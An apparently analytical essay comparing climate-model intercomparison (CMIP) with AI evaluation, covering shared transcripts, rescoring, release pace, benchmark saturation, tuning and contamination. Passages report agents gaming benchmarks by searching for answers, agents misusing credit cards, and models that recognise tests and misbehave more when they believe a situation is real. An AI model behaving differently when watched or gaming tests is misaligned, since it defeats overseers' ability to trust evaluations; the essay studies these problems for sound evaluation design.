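ESMValTool analyses finished output, whereas most AI testing software also runs the experiment by sending questions to an AI model. A test in Inspect has a set of tasks, a "solver" that determines how the AI model works on them, and a "scorer" that marks the result. HELM also runs AI models under standard settings and marks their answers. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, maintains the LM Evaluation Harness, which researchers often use for models with open weights.

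Anyone with these tools can repeat a test while the AI model is still available, but the model generates new answers, which may differ from the originals. A climate scientist who doubts a published figure for a model's rainfall error can download the same output file and recalculate the error, even if the centre retired the model ten years ago.

Newer tools have begun to close this gap. Docent, from the research group Transluce, and Inspect Scout analyse existing transcripts. A researcher describes a behaviour, such as giving up early or exploiting a loophole in the scoring, and another AI model searches the transcripts for it. These tools are the nearest AI equivalents of the climate packages, although an AI model reading a conversation makes more questionable judgements than a program that averages temperatures.

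In 2025 a group led by Princeton researchers ran AI agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks for their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, at a cost of about $40,000. They used an AI model to help inspect the records of these runs and found that some agents had searched the internet for the benchmark instead of solving the task, and others had misused credit cards while booking flights. The group shared the records, so other researchers can look for further problems without paying to run the agents again.

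### Scoring old transcripts again

Running an AI model on test tasks costs much more than scoring the results. Inspect separates the two steps, so a tester can apply a new scorer to a saved log without running the model again. If developers published their transcripts in a common archive, outsiders could rescore them too.

Shared software could remove differences in marking. Suppose two developers each send the same 1,000 harmful requests to their own AI model. The first counts any partial help as a failure and reports 60 failures. The second counts only complete instructions and reports 40, so its model looks safer. If an outsider marked both sets of responses by the first developer's rule and found 60 failures for the first model and 90 for the second, the first would look safer.

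If somebody found a wrong answer in a benchmark's key, the organisers could also re-mark every past model's answers, including those of withdrawn models. They could investigate questions that nobody had thought of when the tests took place. For example, if researchers discovered a new kind of deception in 2027, they could check whether the models of 2026 had already shown it. Climate scientists routinely use CMIP archives in this way.

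Developers would have to save whatever later scoring might need. Running new checks on a software repair requires the finished code, not just a transcript. A new scorer for a simulated network attack might need a record of what the AI model changed on each machine. Finding out what an AI model would have done with more time or better tools would still take a new run.

Hoffman and colleagues suggest that organisers of other climate comparisons could ask centres to run the REF themselves and send in only the results, which would save moving enormous files. An AI programme should probably avoid this option. Transcripts are much smaller than climate data, so AI developers have less need for it, and it would leave outsiders with only the scores.

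A company may also withdraw the AI model that graded the 2026 transcripts. Its replacement may be stricter, so a rise in failures from 2026 to 2028 could be due to the grader alone. The archive could guard against this by keeping a few hundred transcripts graded by people. Each new grader would grade those first, to compare its grades with theirs, and then grade the old transcripts as well as the new ones.

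## Workload, the smaller design of CMIP7 and the pace of AI releases

Shared software makes results quicker to analyse, but modelling centres still have to run the experiments and prepare the data. Many centres found the workload of CMIP6 too heavy, so the organisers redesigned the next phase. AI developers can run many tests in hours or days, but their difficulty would be that a new model may be the most capable for only a few weeks.

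### The load of CMIP6

The 49 centres in CMIP6 could choose from 322 experiments, and the organisers requested 2,062 variables from the simulations. According to Durack and colleagues, there were about 190 experiments when the organisers published their overview in 2016, and scientists kept adding more. Some of the later experiments examined the fall in emissions during the COVID lockdowns.

Centres did not supply everything on the list of variables:

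| Who supplied the variable | Variables | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more groups | 1,500 | 73% |
| One or two groups | 377 | 18% |
| Nobody | 185 | 9% |

A variable supplied by only one or two groups is of little use for comparing models, but those groups still had to calculate, convert and check it. Durack and colleagues attribute the gaps partly to tight deadlines and partly to the length of the list, which no single person at a centre or among the organisers could review carefully. Some variables were hard to produce, and others didn't seem worth the trouble. Even so, the long list brought in more usable data than CMIP5, in which only about 670 variables came from at least three groups.

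Sixteen experiments, or 5% of those in the archive, accounted for about 91% of the downloads recorded up to November 2024. The historical run, the control run and the projections of future climate made up 76% of downloads. These figures cover only nine of the 30 data centres and leave out people who work on copies in commercial cloud services. Downloads are also a poor measure of scientific value, because an experiment that interests only a few specialists may explain why the models disagree about clouds.

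*Coordinating climate modeling to stimulate climate science*, from the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology, puts the programme's cost at $3 billion, which appears to be the only published estimate. The institute doesn't say which years or expenses this covers. If all of it had been spent on CMIP6, the average would be about $61 million for each of the 49 centres.

In January 2024 the CMIP International Project Office asked modelling centres about a draft list of priority experiments for CMIP's next phase. Its *Fast Track v1 survey analysis* (2024) reports that one centre put the computing load at 5,500 to 7,500 simulated years. If a model simulates ten years per day on the supercomputer, 6,500 years, the midpoint of that range, would take 650 days.

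Centres save time by running several simulations at once, but they can't split one simulation into decades and run those side by side, because each year starts where the last one ended. At ten simulated years a day, a 400-year control run takes at least 40 days. Before it starts, the modellers have to let the simulated ocean and land settle, and some parts of the climate system take thousands of simulated years to settle. A 2,000-year settling period would add another 200 days.

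Respondents to the survey were just as concerned about staff time. One wrote that the human effort an experiment needs can vary from minimal to "potentially prohibitive". Others complained that the CMIP6 organisers had kept changing the list of variables, which caused substantial extra work, and asked them to freeze the list early next time.

### Critics who want a separate service

Bjorn Stevens, who helped to design CMIP6, thinks that CMIP should not be responsible for the routine climate projections that governments and planners need. According to the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's summary of his 2024 commentary, CMIP provides these projections through an infrastructure built for research, which he argues serves society poorly and stifles scientific creativity. He would create a separate operational service to produce the projections and free CMIP from the IPCC's schedule, so that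 researchers could again move quickly to new questions.

"Operational" here means run something like a weather service, which issues forecasts every day with dedicated staff and computers. Christian Jakob and two colleagues had made a similar case in a 2023 journal article, *The need to operationalize climate modelling*. The complaint is older than either paper. Durack and colleagues recall that after CMIP3 some scientists wanted to pool resources across centres to produce very detailed regional predictions.

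The download figures support the critics. If three-quarters of the demand is for a historical run, a control run and some projections, a service could probably meet it without researchers who would rather be improving their models. The plan's weak point is public funding. Dunne and colleagues point out that no centre or country can yet run such a service. If governments paid for one out of existing research budgets, the modelling centres could have less money for the work that Stevens wants to protect.

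Stevens's view that CMIP3 had already taught most of the lessons is harder to accept. Observations show that the western tropical Pacific has warmed strongly while the east has cooled slightly. On average the models show the opposite pattern, and Dunne and colleagues report that the observed trends lie at the edge of the CMIP6 range or outside it. The pattern of warming there affects clouds and weather around the world. Scientists are more certain of the mismatch now than they could have been at the time of CMIP3, because the observational record is longer. New simulations that run closer to the present are a good way to test whether newer models do better.

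### What changed in CMIP7

The rush to finish for the IPCC was only part of the problem in CMIP6. Many independent projects also sent requests to the centres, and according to Dunne and colleagues, the organisers' attempt to combine them made them look like one enormous demand. CMIP7 therefore separates three kinds of work:

| Part of CMIP7 | Must a centre do it? | Who sets the timetable? |
|---|---|---|
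| DECK, the baseline experiments | Yes | CMIP, for each new model |
| Assessment Fast Track | No, each experiment is optional | CMIP, with the next IPCC reports in mind |
| Community projects | No | Each project |

*How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science* (Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) counts 40 community projects, which still use CMIP's input data, file standards and archive.

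All 25 centres that answered the 2024 survey planned to contribute to CMIP7 and to run the proposed projections of future climate. Between 11 and 19 centres planned to run each of the other experiments on the draft list. An optional list of experiments can therefore still produce enough results for a comparison, at least among 25 volunteers.

Centres have less to finish by a deadline in CMIP7, but the compulsory part has grown because the DECK now includes more experiments and longer runs. Some respondents still called the draft Fast Track huge. Others wanted more new content in it, and one centre said it was seeking extra funding on the argument that CMIP7 would be more than a repeat of CMIP6. Repeating old experiments lets scientists measure progress, but it is hard to ask a government to pay for it.

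Hewitt, Flato and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provision of regularly updated climate data*, go further toward the critics' position. They write that a consultation found it unsustainable for centres to keep working as they had in earlier phases, and propose what CMIP calls a "Sustained Mode". Modellers would extend the historical runs every year and produce new projections every five years, in step with the global stocktake, the regular review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Research projects would continue at their own pace, and centres would not need a new model for each round of projections.

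A yearly update would need little computing. At ten simulated years a day, one more year takes under two and a half hours per run. Supplying reliable input data quickly is harder. CMIP7's historical runs end in 2021 because estimates of more recent emissions of some pollutants are too uncertain.

Hewitt and colleagues would start with a trial of the yearly input data and try the projections later. Eventually a semi-operational body would take over the work. They admit that it would need steady funding, and that CMIP's organisation would have to change in ways nobody has settled.

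### CMIP7 in 2026

CMIP7 had a difficult start. In notices to modelling groups, CMIP (2026) recorded a series of corrections and postponements:

| Date in 2026 | Notice |
|---|---|
| 12 February | Ozone data for the historical run contain an error; centres should rerun simulations if possible |
| 16 February | New advice on which ozone data to use in the control run |
| 14 April | Input data are complete for the first two future scenarios; the archive will open on 11 May |
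| 22 May | The archive will open on 1 June |
| 4 June | The archive is ready for data |

The ozone error was a sudden jump between the control-run data and the historical-run data, so a model that used both would have received a change in ozone in 1850 that never happened. The corrected historical data contain about 10% more ozone. At ten simulated years a day, a model takes 17 days to repeat the 172-year historical run, and many centres do that run several times to measure natural variability.

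One version of the emissions data for the two priority scenarios, "high" and "very low", wrongly gave zero emissions from forest and grassland fires, so CMIP asked centres that had used it to rerun their simulations. The list of variables also kept changing, although the centres had asked the organisers to freeze it. CMIP's news page lists eight versions between November 2024 and December 2025, one of which was withdrawn within days. A ninth was due in June 2026, but it affected less than 1% of the variables.

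These problems also delay people who don't run climate models. In April the organisers of ISIMIP, a project that studies how climate change affects things like crops and rivers, asked modelling centres for their finished control and historical runs before the projections were ready. They wanted to start preparing early because they feared missing the next IPCC assessment.

According to Dingley and colleagues, CMIP expected the first datasets by summer 2026 and recommended that centres publish most of the rest by the end of that year. Some centres had warned in the 2024 survey that the end of 2026 was too early. These centres were developing new models, and a few planned to use a CMIP6 model for some or all of the work because of the deadline. The IPCC's unsettled timetable also makes planning harder.

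### Climate years and AI weeks

Planning for CMIP6 began in 2013, and the organisers expected work to start in 2015. The first data appeared in May 2018, and the IPCC published its report on the physical science in 2021. According to yearly figures from Durack and colleagues, centres published about 40% of the CMIP6 data after 2021, too late for that report, though other research could still use it.

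AI moves much faster than CMIP. By Epoch AI's count, the lead among AI models changed hands 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. Over almost exactly the same 28 months, CMIP went from public consultation on the Fast Track to opening the archive to CMIP7 data.

Seventeen changes in 28 months is about 0.6 a month. A one-year test cycle would therefore see 12 × 17/28 ≈ 7 changes of lead, or about eight leading models if the one at the start is included. The same rate can be applied to other periods:

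| Period | Length | Changes of lead at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| One-year test cycle | 12 months | 7 |
| CMIP7's first full list of variables to the opening of the archive | 18 months | 11 |
| CMIP6's first data to the IPCC report | 39 months | 24 |
| Start of CMIP6 planning to the IPCC report | About 8 years | 58 |

If an AI programme took six months to agree on its tests, two months to run them and four months to check and publish the results, its report would describe models that were at least four months old. A new model would have taken the lead two or three times since the tests ended. The report would be useful to a hospital still using one of the tested models, but not to a company or government deciding whether the newest model is safe to release.

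In this example the tests take only two months, and a well-prepared developer could probably run most of them in days. The rest of the cycle is committee work and checking. A climate programme can't shorten its cycle much by holding quicker meetings, because the simulations also take months. An AI programme could, if it agreed on the tests in advance and ran them whenever a developer finished a model.

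The rate could change, since it is based on just over two years of data and developers may slow down, as Amodei has urged. But even at half the rate, three or four new leaders would appear each year.

### Tests that stop separating models

An agreed test is also useful for only a limited time. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's set of mathematics problems. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best AI model solved about 5% of the problems. About 14 months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of the 43 problems in a corrected set, and Epoch declared the test saturated. Because OpenAI had access to many FrontierMath problems, Astra's score is weaker evidence about what its rivals could do.

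CMIP6's organisers published their overview in 2016, about two years before the first data appeared. If an AI committee had chosen Tier 4 as a common test at its launch and then taken that long to produce results, models would have saturated the test ten months before the first results appeared.

When models score near the top of the scale, a small test can't show which is better. Suppose one model would fail 1% of a very large set of similar problems and another would fail 2%. Testers can detect this gap only if it is at least about two standard errors. The standard error of the difference is √((0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98)/n), where n is the number of problems given to each model. Setting twice this equal to 0.01 gives n ≈ 1,200. With 43 problems the standard error is 2.6 percentage points, so the 1-point gap would be too small to detect. Writing another 1,150 problems at the level of Tier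 4 would be very expensive, and all of them would soon be too easy as well.

Some measures stay useful longer. METR's time horizon is measured in hours and has no maximum, although METR still needs tasks long enough to challenge the newest models. Testers can also make a simulated network attack harder by adding defenders or reducing the token budget.

A saturated safety test should usually stay in use. If every model refuses 99% of requests for help with a poison, the test no longer ranks them, but it would still identify a new model that refused only 80%. Organisers can drop a mathematics test when nearly every model passes it, but they should keep a test of dangerous behaviour for as long as the behaviour would be dangerous.

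### A fixed core and replaceable tests

CMIP manages its long list of experiments by having every new model run a small core that seldom changes, while other experiments are added and dropped. An AI programme could do the same. Each developer would run the core before releasing a model and choose from a list of newer tests, which the organisers would revise every year or so. If the core took three weeks from start to publication and the developer began it on the day of release, a model that led for the median seven weeks would still be in the lead for four weeks after its results were published.

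The core tests would take little labour. Suppose six developers each release four models a year, and an outside checker spends ten working days on each core run, reading the logs and a sample of the transcripts. That is 24 × 10 = 240 days, or slightly more than one full-time job. If every developer also ran 20 optional tests on each model, and each test took two days to check, that would add 24 × 20 × 2 = 960 days, or more than four jobs. Most of the work would come from the long list of optional tests, as it did from the optional experiments in CMIP6.

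Developers could run fewer optional tests, but their models would then be harder to compare. The least popular experiments in the 2024 survey attracted 11 of 25 centres, or 44%. At the same rate, only two or three of six AI developers would run a test. One survey respondent suggested setting a target number of models for each experiment and spreading the work among the centres. This suits climate science, where analysts mostly want a range of results, but it suits AI less well, because buyers and governments want to compare particular companies. If each of six developers ran a random ten of the 20 tests, each test would have three results on average, but any two companies would share only about five tests.

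Replacing tests also makes it harder to measure progress. Organisers can run the old and new questions on the same models to convert one score into the other, but each conversion has some error. If these errors are independent and each has a standard error of 3 percentage points, the combined standard error after four replacements is √4 × 3 = 6 points. If each set lasts 14 months, four replacements take less than five years, and by then a 10-point improvement could plausibly be due to conversion error. Developers would also have to keep old models running long enough to take the new tests.

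Some tests can't be run for every release, however small the core. A trial of whether an AI model helps untrained people do dangerous laboratory work requires volunteers, a laboratory and a comparison group without the model, and can take months. By the time it ends, the leading model will probably have changed more than once. Researchers could run such a trial once a year on the best model available and use quicker tests to judge whether a newer model is likely to be much more helpful. The quicker tests would give weaker evidence than a new trial, especially for a model far ahead of the one in the last trial.

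An unexpected danger may also appear between revisions. CMIP added its lockdown experiments during CMIP6, but its registration system was too inflexible to accept a new project, so the organisers filed them under an existing one. An AI programme would need a faster procedure. For example, a few government institutes could add a temporary test within weeks, and the full committee could decide later whether to keep it.

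Errors in a common test would affect every developer at once, as the ozone error did in climate modelling. A bug in the core harness might make all models look worse at using a web browser. The organisers would have to fix the bug, give the harness a new version number and ask developers to repeat the affected tests. Repeating tests on AI models would usually take days instead of weeks. But the correction would come too late for any release decision the faulty results had already influenced, so organisers should try each new version on a few older models first.

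The critics of CMIP would probably advise AI evaluators not to have the same people design tests and check routine runs. The few groups that are good at inventing tests could lose most of their time to checking, as climate researchers have lost time to routine projections. A standing service with its own staff could run and check the core tests, while research groups designed the tests that would eventually replace some of them. Developers, governments or both would have to pay for the service. After 30 years of CMIP, Hewitt and colleagues are still looking for steady funding for the climate version.

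## Tuning models toward the tests

A developer that knows which tests its AI model will face can adjust the model until the scores improve, even if the model gets no better at anything else. Climate modellers can do something similar, because they have already seen the temperature record that outsiders use to judge their models. This adjustment, which they call tuning, is a normal part of building a climate model, but they disagree about how far it should go.

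### What climate modellers adjust

Near the end of a model's development, its builders choose values for uncertain parameters so that the simulated climate matches selected observations. *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) reports that most centres aim for a simulated planet that sends back to space about as much energy as it receives from the Sun, at a realistic temperature. An error of 1 watt per square metre in this balance typically shifts the global temperature by 0.5 to 1.5°C. Clouds cool the planet by about 20 watts per square metre overall, so a 5% mistake in their effect is enough to cause such an error.

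Several centres adjust the parameter that sets how fast ice crystals fall. If the crystals fall faster, the simulated planet has less ice cloud, so it absorbs more sunlight and loses more heat. Modellers try several speeds and keep one at which the gains and losses balance. They usually adjust many parameters together. In *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model through equation discovery*, researchers varied 13 parameters of the ICON climate model by hand and drew on about 300 simulations.

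Different settings can give equally good results. *Tuning the climate of a global model* (2012) compares three plausible versions of the Max Planck Institute's model, each tuned differently. Their climate sensitivities differed less than the institute's scientists had expected.

Some errors don't respond to tuning. For example, many models simulate a band of heavy rain on each side of the equator in the Pacific, and modellers have failed to tune the extra band away.

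### How much the centres disclose

In 2014 Hourdin and colleagues surveyed 23 modelling centres, and 22 said they adjusted parameters. The centres disagreed about whether to tune toward twentieth-century warming. It was a very important or decisive target for 35%, while 30% would not consider it at all during development. CMIP5 had not required centres to describe their tuning. Hourdin and colleagues suggest that modellers saw tuning as tinkering that didn't deserve a publication, and that some feared that describing it would give arguments to people who reject climate projections.

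Schmidt, Bader and colleagues (2017), in *Practice and philosophy of climate model tuning across six U.S. modeling centers*, found that none of the six used the past temperature trend directly as a tuning target. Several used it less directly:

| Centre | Use of the historical record |
|---|---|
| Department of Energy | Conditions of 2000 had to give a warmer climate than those of 1850 |
| Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory | Kept the ratio of forcing to sensitivity close to that of its previous model |
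| National Center for Atmospheric Research | Wanted a "reasonable" warming trend but did not fine-tune it |
| NASA Goddard Institute for Space Studies | None for the trend, but fixed one aerosol effect in some versions |
| Two centres that mainly make forecasts | None; they tuned to weather and seasonal forecasts |

A reviewer asked what justified the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory's ratio. Schmidt's group explained in *Response to Second Review* (2017) that the laboratory's previous model had simulated past temperatures reasonably well. The modellers had therefore used the temperature record without setting it as a target. This constrained the new model only loosely, and it warmed less than the real planet.

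*Practice and philosophy of climate* (2017), a blog post by the editor who handled the paper, quotes its lead author, Gavin Schmidt, who was tired of explaining that climate models aren't tuned to twentieth-century trends. That is true of his own centre but too strong as a general statement, given the 35% in the earlier survey.

Some centres now publish details of their tuning. *GISS‐E2.1*, which describes a later model from Schmidt's centre, reports that the modellers raised a humidity threshold for clouds from 0.54 to 0.655 to balance the energy budget of 1850. They also set the cooling from aerosols' effect on clouds in 2000 to 1 watt per square metre. Anyone comparing the model with others can take both choices into account.

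### The model that was too sensitive

*Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model* (Mauritsen and Roeckner, 2020) gives the fullest account of tuning to past warming. The Max Planck Institute's CMIP5 model had a climate sensitivity of about 3.5°C and simulated more warming over the twentieth century than actually occurred. After CMIP5, the institute's scientists found programming errors that affected energy conservation and clouds. They finished correcting the atmosphere model in October 2013 and soon found that its climate sensitivity had doubled to about 7°C. In the corrected model, low tropical clouds, which reflect sunlight, disappeared quickly as the simulated planet warmed.

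The scientists did not want to put the errors back, and they could not adjust aerosols to offset the extra warming, so they decided to lower the model's sensitivity. They aimed for 3°C and, when this proved difficult, discussed rejecting any version above 4°C.

The usual way to calculate climate sensitivity is to quadruple carbon dioxide in a coupled model, but bringing the ocean into balance first takes weeks or months. The scientists used a shortcut that ran overnight. They simulated the atmosphere for ten years over observed sea temperatures and for another ten with the sea 4°C warmer. The change in energy balance gave them λ, the heat loss per degree of warming. They then scaled the known sensitivity of the old model:

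new sensitivity ≈ 3.5 × (old λ / new λ)

The corrected model's λ was about half the old one, which gave 3.5 × 2 = 7°C.

| Stage | Climate sensitivity | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| CMIP5 model | 3.5°C | None |
| Corrected atmosphere | About 7°C | Programming errors removed |
| Intermediate coupled version | 4.8°C | More mixing between shallow clouds and the surrounding air, among other changes |
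| Final model | 2.8°C | Further adjustments to clouds |

The most effective change was to how much the rising air in shallow clouds mixes with the drier air around them. The scientists first increased this mixing tenfold, which largely removed the extra sensitivity, but other changes then pushed the estimate back up to nearly 5°C. The next version had sea ice that was too thin and too little rain over tropical land. They solved this by making it easier for low clouds to form under a layer of warm air.

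The scientists compared the average temperature for 1976–2005 with that for 1850–1899 in 100 simulations from one version of the final model and ten from another. On average, the warming in both versions closely matched the observed warming.

### Why the match is weaker evidence

A climate model can reproduce the observed warming for the wrong reasons. Hourdin and colleagues approximate warming as ΔT ≈ F/(λ + κ), written here with λ as a positive number. F is the forcing so far, λ is the extra heat lost to space per degree of warming, and κ is the heat that the deep ocean takes up per degree. A sensitive model has a small λ, but it can still match the observed warming if strong aerosol cooling makes F smaller.

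The following table uses invented figures. Both models have κ = 0.7 and the same greenhouse forcing, which is 2.8 watts per square metre today and 5.0 in the future. Aerosol cooling falls by half in both models as countries clean up their air.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Climate sensitivity | 3.1°C | 5.0°C |
| Aerosol cooling today | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Warming so far | (2.8 − 0.8)/2.0 = 1.0°C | (2.8 − 1.3)/1.5 = 1.0°C |
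| Future warming | (5.0 − 0.4)/2.0 = 2.3°C | (5.0 − 0.65)/1.5 = 2.9°C |

Nobody could tell these models apart from their warming so far, but their projections differ by 0.6°C.

The timing of past warming gives some information beyond the total. Mauritsen and Roeckner used a simple two-layer calculation to estimate that a model with a sensitivity of 7°C would have warmed about 0.5°C too much. Raising its aerosol cooling from 0.65 to about 1.5 watts per square metre corrected the total but left the simulated planet too cold from the 1960s to the early 2000s.

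Suppose that, without tuning, 80% of good models and 20% of bad ones would match the observed warming. Someone who thinks a model is equally likely to be good or bad should then raise their confidence that it is good from 50% to 80% if it matches. If centres keep tuning until their models match, perhaps 95% of good models and 85% of bad ones will match, and a match should raise confidence only to about 53%. Because the Max Planck scientists were open about their tuning, readers know not to count the match in the model's favour, though this openness doesn't restore the lost evidence.

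Mauritsen and Roeckner also noticed that CMIP3 and CMIP5 contained fewer very sensitive models than they would expect if development were partly random. Modellers may have discarded such models without reporting them, or there may have been too few models to produce a smooth distribution.

### Temperatures that nobody had seen

Modellers can't tune to measurements that don't exist yet, so Zeke Hausfather's study of 17 old projections is good evidence against the suspicion that models only reproduce a known past. Ten of the 17 matched the warming that followed. The often quoted figure of 14 comes from a second comparison, which adjusted for differences between the forcing modellers assumed and the forcing that occurred.

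The second comparison is fair because emissions depend on people. Suppose a projection assumed forcing would rise by 0.6 watts per square metre per decade and predicted 0.3°C of warming per decade. If forcing rose by only 0.4 and the planet warmed by 0.2°C, the predicted warming was too high but the warming per unit of forcing was right. Similarly, James Hansen's 1988 projection overestimated later warming by about half, largely because it assumed too much methane and too many of the gases that countries later restricted to protect the ozone layer.

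These successes are better evidence about past models than about those in CMIP7, which are far more complicated and whose builders know the recent temperatures. Schmidt and colleagues recommend other tests on conditions not used in tuning, including forecasts of the effects of volcanic eruptions and simulations of ancient climates. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, Hansen's group predicted a temporary cooling of about 0.5°C, and the planet cooled by roughly that much.

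Simulating ancient climates can reveal flaws in a model that reproduces recent ones well. In 2021 Jiang Zhu and colleagues used CESM2, an American model with a climate sensitivity above 5°C, to simulate the last ice age. The simulated planet was more than 11°C colder than before industrialisation, far colder than evidence such as ocean sediments suggests. They concluded that the model's sensitivity was too high. Estimates of ancient temperatures are uncertain, but not by enough to explain a gap of several degrees.

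### Test questions in the training data

Developers train AI models on huge collections of web text, and many benchmarks are published on the web with their answers. Researchers call the overlap between training data and test data contamination. A neural network with billions of parameters can easily memorise a benchmark, unlike a climate model with 13 adjustable parameters, which has too few to memorise a century of weather.

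In 2024 researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, wrote new problems in the style of GSM8K, a public test of school mathematics. Some AI models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the leading models did about as well on both tests. Contamination of training data with test problems therefore inflated some developers' scores but probably did not account for most of the leading models' progress.

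Contamination is also hard to detect. In a 2023 experiment, researchers trained a fairly small AI model on reworded test questions, and it scored about as well as GPT-4 on several benchmarks. The usual check, which searches the training data for identical strings of words, missed the reworded questions, so a developer could run it, find nothing, and report a contaminated score in good faith.

Comparing scores on old and new questions works better, but testers have to allow for differences in difficulty. Suppose an AI model scores 85% on an old set and 75% on a new one. An earlier model, trained before the old set existed, scores 62% on the old set and 60% on the new one. The new questions are then about 2 points harder, and contamination could explain the other 8 points of the first model's drop.

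### Entering only the best version

A developer can rank higher on a leaderboard by testing many versions of an AI model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Cohere and several universities, reported that Meta tested 27 private versions on LMArena before releasing Llama 4, which LMArena's policy allowed. Cohere competes with Meta, and LMArena disputed parts of the analysis, but the best of many noisy scores tends to overstate a model's ability whether or not the paper's analysis is right.

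If every version is equally good, the highest score belongs to the luckiest. Suppose each score has a standard error of 10 points:

| Versions tested | Average excess of the best score over the true one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 3 | 8 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |

On LMArena's scale, a model with a 20-point lead wins about 53% of votes. That small advantage can move it up several places when the leaders are close. If the versions really differ, choosing the best is ordinary product development, and only part of its lead is luck. Either way, the developer can remove the error by retesting the chosen version on new votes and publishing only the second score.

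Climate scientists have a similar worry about discarded models, because outsiders see only what a centre releases. But a climate centre needs months to produce another finished model, while an AI developer can produce many versions in a week.

### Tests that reject correct answers

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that tests models on repairing software from real open-source projects, using hidden checks. OpenAI helped create it by paying programmers to remove bad problems. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit that found serious defects in many of the problems it examined, including checks that rejected correct repairs. The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, and OpenAI stopped treating the benchmark as a good measure of progress. Another OpenAI audit in 2026 found faulty problems in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that Scale AI had designed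 partly to resist contamination.

Contamination gives a model a larger advantage when a benchmark's checks are faulty. Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 500 problems accept only a repair that uses a particular function name, which the instructions don't mention. A model that has never seen the answers will fail nearly all of the 50, however good it is, so it can hardly score above 90%. A contaminated model can score 95%, and readers would think it was the better programmer.

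OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified concentrated on problems that AI models often failed. This is a sensible way to find checks that reject good answers, but it is poorly suited to finding those that accept bad ones. Developers have little reason to look for mistakes that raise their own scores, so shared tests would need auditors who also examine the answers that passed.

Removing a fault can also make a good model look worse, as the Max Planck scientists found when they corrected their code. An AI developer that removed test questions from its training data might see its scores fall, and its customers might think its model had become less capable.

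### Models that recognise a test

Climate modellers don't have to worry that their model will recognise a test and behave differently, but AI testers do.

In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI trained AI models not to break rules secretly. The misconduct became much rarer in tests, but the models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Models behaved better when the researchers edited this reasoning to say that they were being tested, and worse when the researchers edited it to say that the situation was real. Anthropic got a similar result that year by suppressing the internal activity linked to test recognition in one of its models, which then misbehaved somewhat more.

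A developer can therefore improve a safety score without making the AI model much safer. If a model recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes to be real, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.1 × 5% = 0.5%. The rate in use would be ten times higher. Further training to lower the measured rate might improve the model's behaviour, or it might only make the model better at recognising tests.

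More realistic tests would help, as would keeping some tests entirely out of training. But if a developer retrains the model after every bad result on those tests and then runs them again, it will gradually train toward them too. Neither measure addresses a model that suspects it is being tested whenever it gets a chance to do something forbidden.

### Disclosure and held-out tests

Hourdin and colleagues asked centres to publish their tuning targets with their CMIP6 data, and Schmidt and colleagues wanted a list of targets in every paper that describes a model. An AI developer could do the same for each common test. The *Response to Second Review* adds a useful distinction between tuning to a measurement and monitoring it, where modellers act only if the value strays outside an acceptable range. For AI, the distinction could look like this:

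| How the developer used the test | Value of a good score as evidence |
|---|---|
| Trained on its questions or close copies | Almost none |
| Compared versions and kept the best scorer | Some, if the developer reports how many it tried |
| Monitored it and would have acted only on a very bad result | More |
| Ran it for the first time on the final version | Most |

Hourdin and colleagues also suggest that centres publish two versions of a model that differ only in their tuning. A post on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, argues that groups should use alternative tunings to show more of the uncertainty. An AI developer could publish its model's scores before and after training aimed at a particular kind of test. A big gain on the common test but none on a related one would suggest that the model had learned to do well on that test without gaining the skill it is meant to measure.

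Held-out tests can work for AI too. AIMIP held back a decade of weather and added a test with an ocean warmer than any on record. For a language model, somebody outside the companies could write new questions and keep them secret. But the questions usually have to pass through the developer's servers, so the developer could record them. Testers would need a binding promise from the developer not to keep the questions, or a method like Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot. Without either, they should treat a set of questions as public after its first use.

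Another option is to use only questions published after the AI model's training data ends, as LiveCodeBench does with dated problems from programming competitions. This approach costs less than writing secret questions, but a new problem may closely resemble an old one, and the questions are new only until developers collect their next batch of training data.

A common test would increase the temptation to tune, because every developer would know the target. Hourdin and colleagues warn that if modellers all tuned to one agreed combination of measures, the differences between their models would shrink while the uncertainty remained hidden. A shared core of AI tests would therefore need to include some that no developer had seen.

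### Where the climate remedies run out

Every year, weather services record new temperatures, rainfall and sea ice that modellers could not have tuned their existing models to match. The services collect the data for their own purposes, so nobody has to design a new test. AI has no equivalent, though forecasting tests such as ForecastBench may come closest. They ask AI models about events that haven't happened yet, so developers can't put the answers in the training data. But these tests measure only how well a model predicts events, and a model that predicts well may still give harmful medical advice or delete somebody's files.

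Records of real AI use also arrive continuously, but conversations don't come with correct answers. Somebody has to judge whether the model's advice was good, and often nobody learns what happened to the person who took it.

Commercial incentives also make disclosure harder. The Max Planck scientists could publish a paper admitting that they had tuned their model to past warming, but a developer that admitted training on close copies of a test would discredit a score it advertises. Self-reported tuning targets would therefore be much less reliable in AI than in climate science, unless outsiders could check them against the training records. METR's staff at Anthropic might be able to do this because their access extends to training, but a university that downloads published answers could not.

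## When the models being compared are alike

Climate models resemble each other because modelling centres tune them toward the same targets, copy code from one another, hire each other's scientists and rely on the same theories of how clouds behave. If two centres use the same cloud formula, both models will share any error in it, so their agreement is not evidence that the formula is right. AI developers have a similar problem, because they train their models on much of the same text.

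Pirtle and colleagues (2010) noted that researchers commonly treated climate models as independent. A researcher who does this counts agreement among 30 models as 30 separate confirmations.

### Family trees of climate models

CMIP grew from 21 models in its first phase to more than 100, according to Hassler and colleagues, but many of the newer models are related to older ones. PCIC's *Climate Model Genealogy* (2024), a brief from a Canadian climate research group, describes two ways this happens. A group may use another group's ocean or atmosphere code, or write its own version of a component from a published description.

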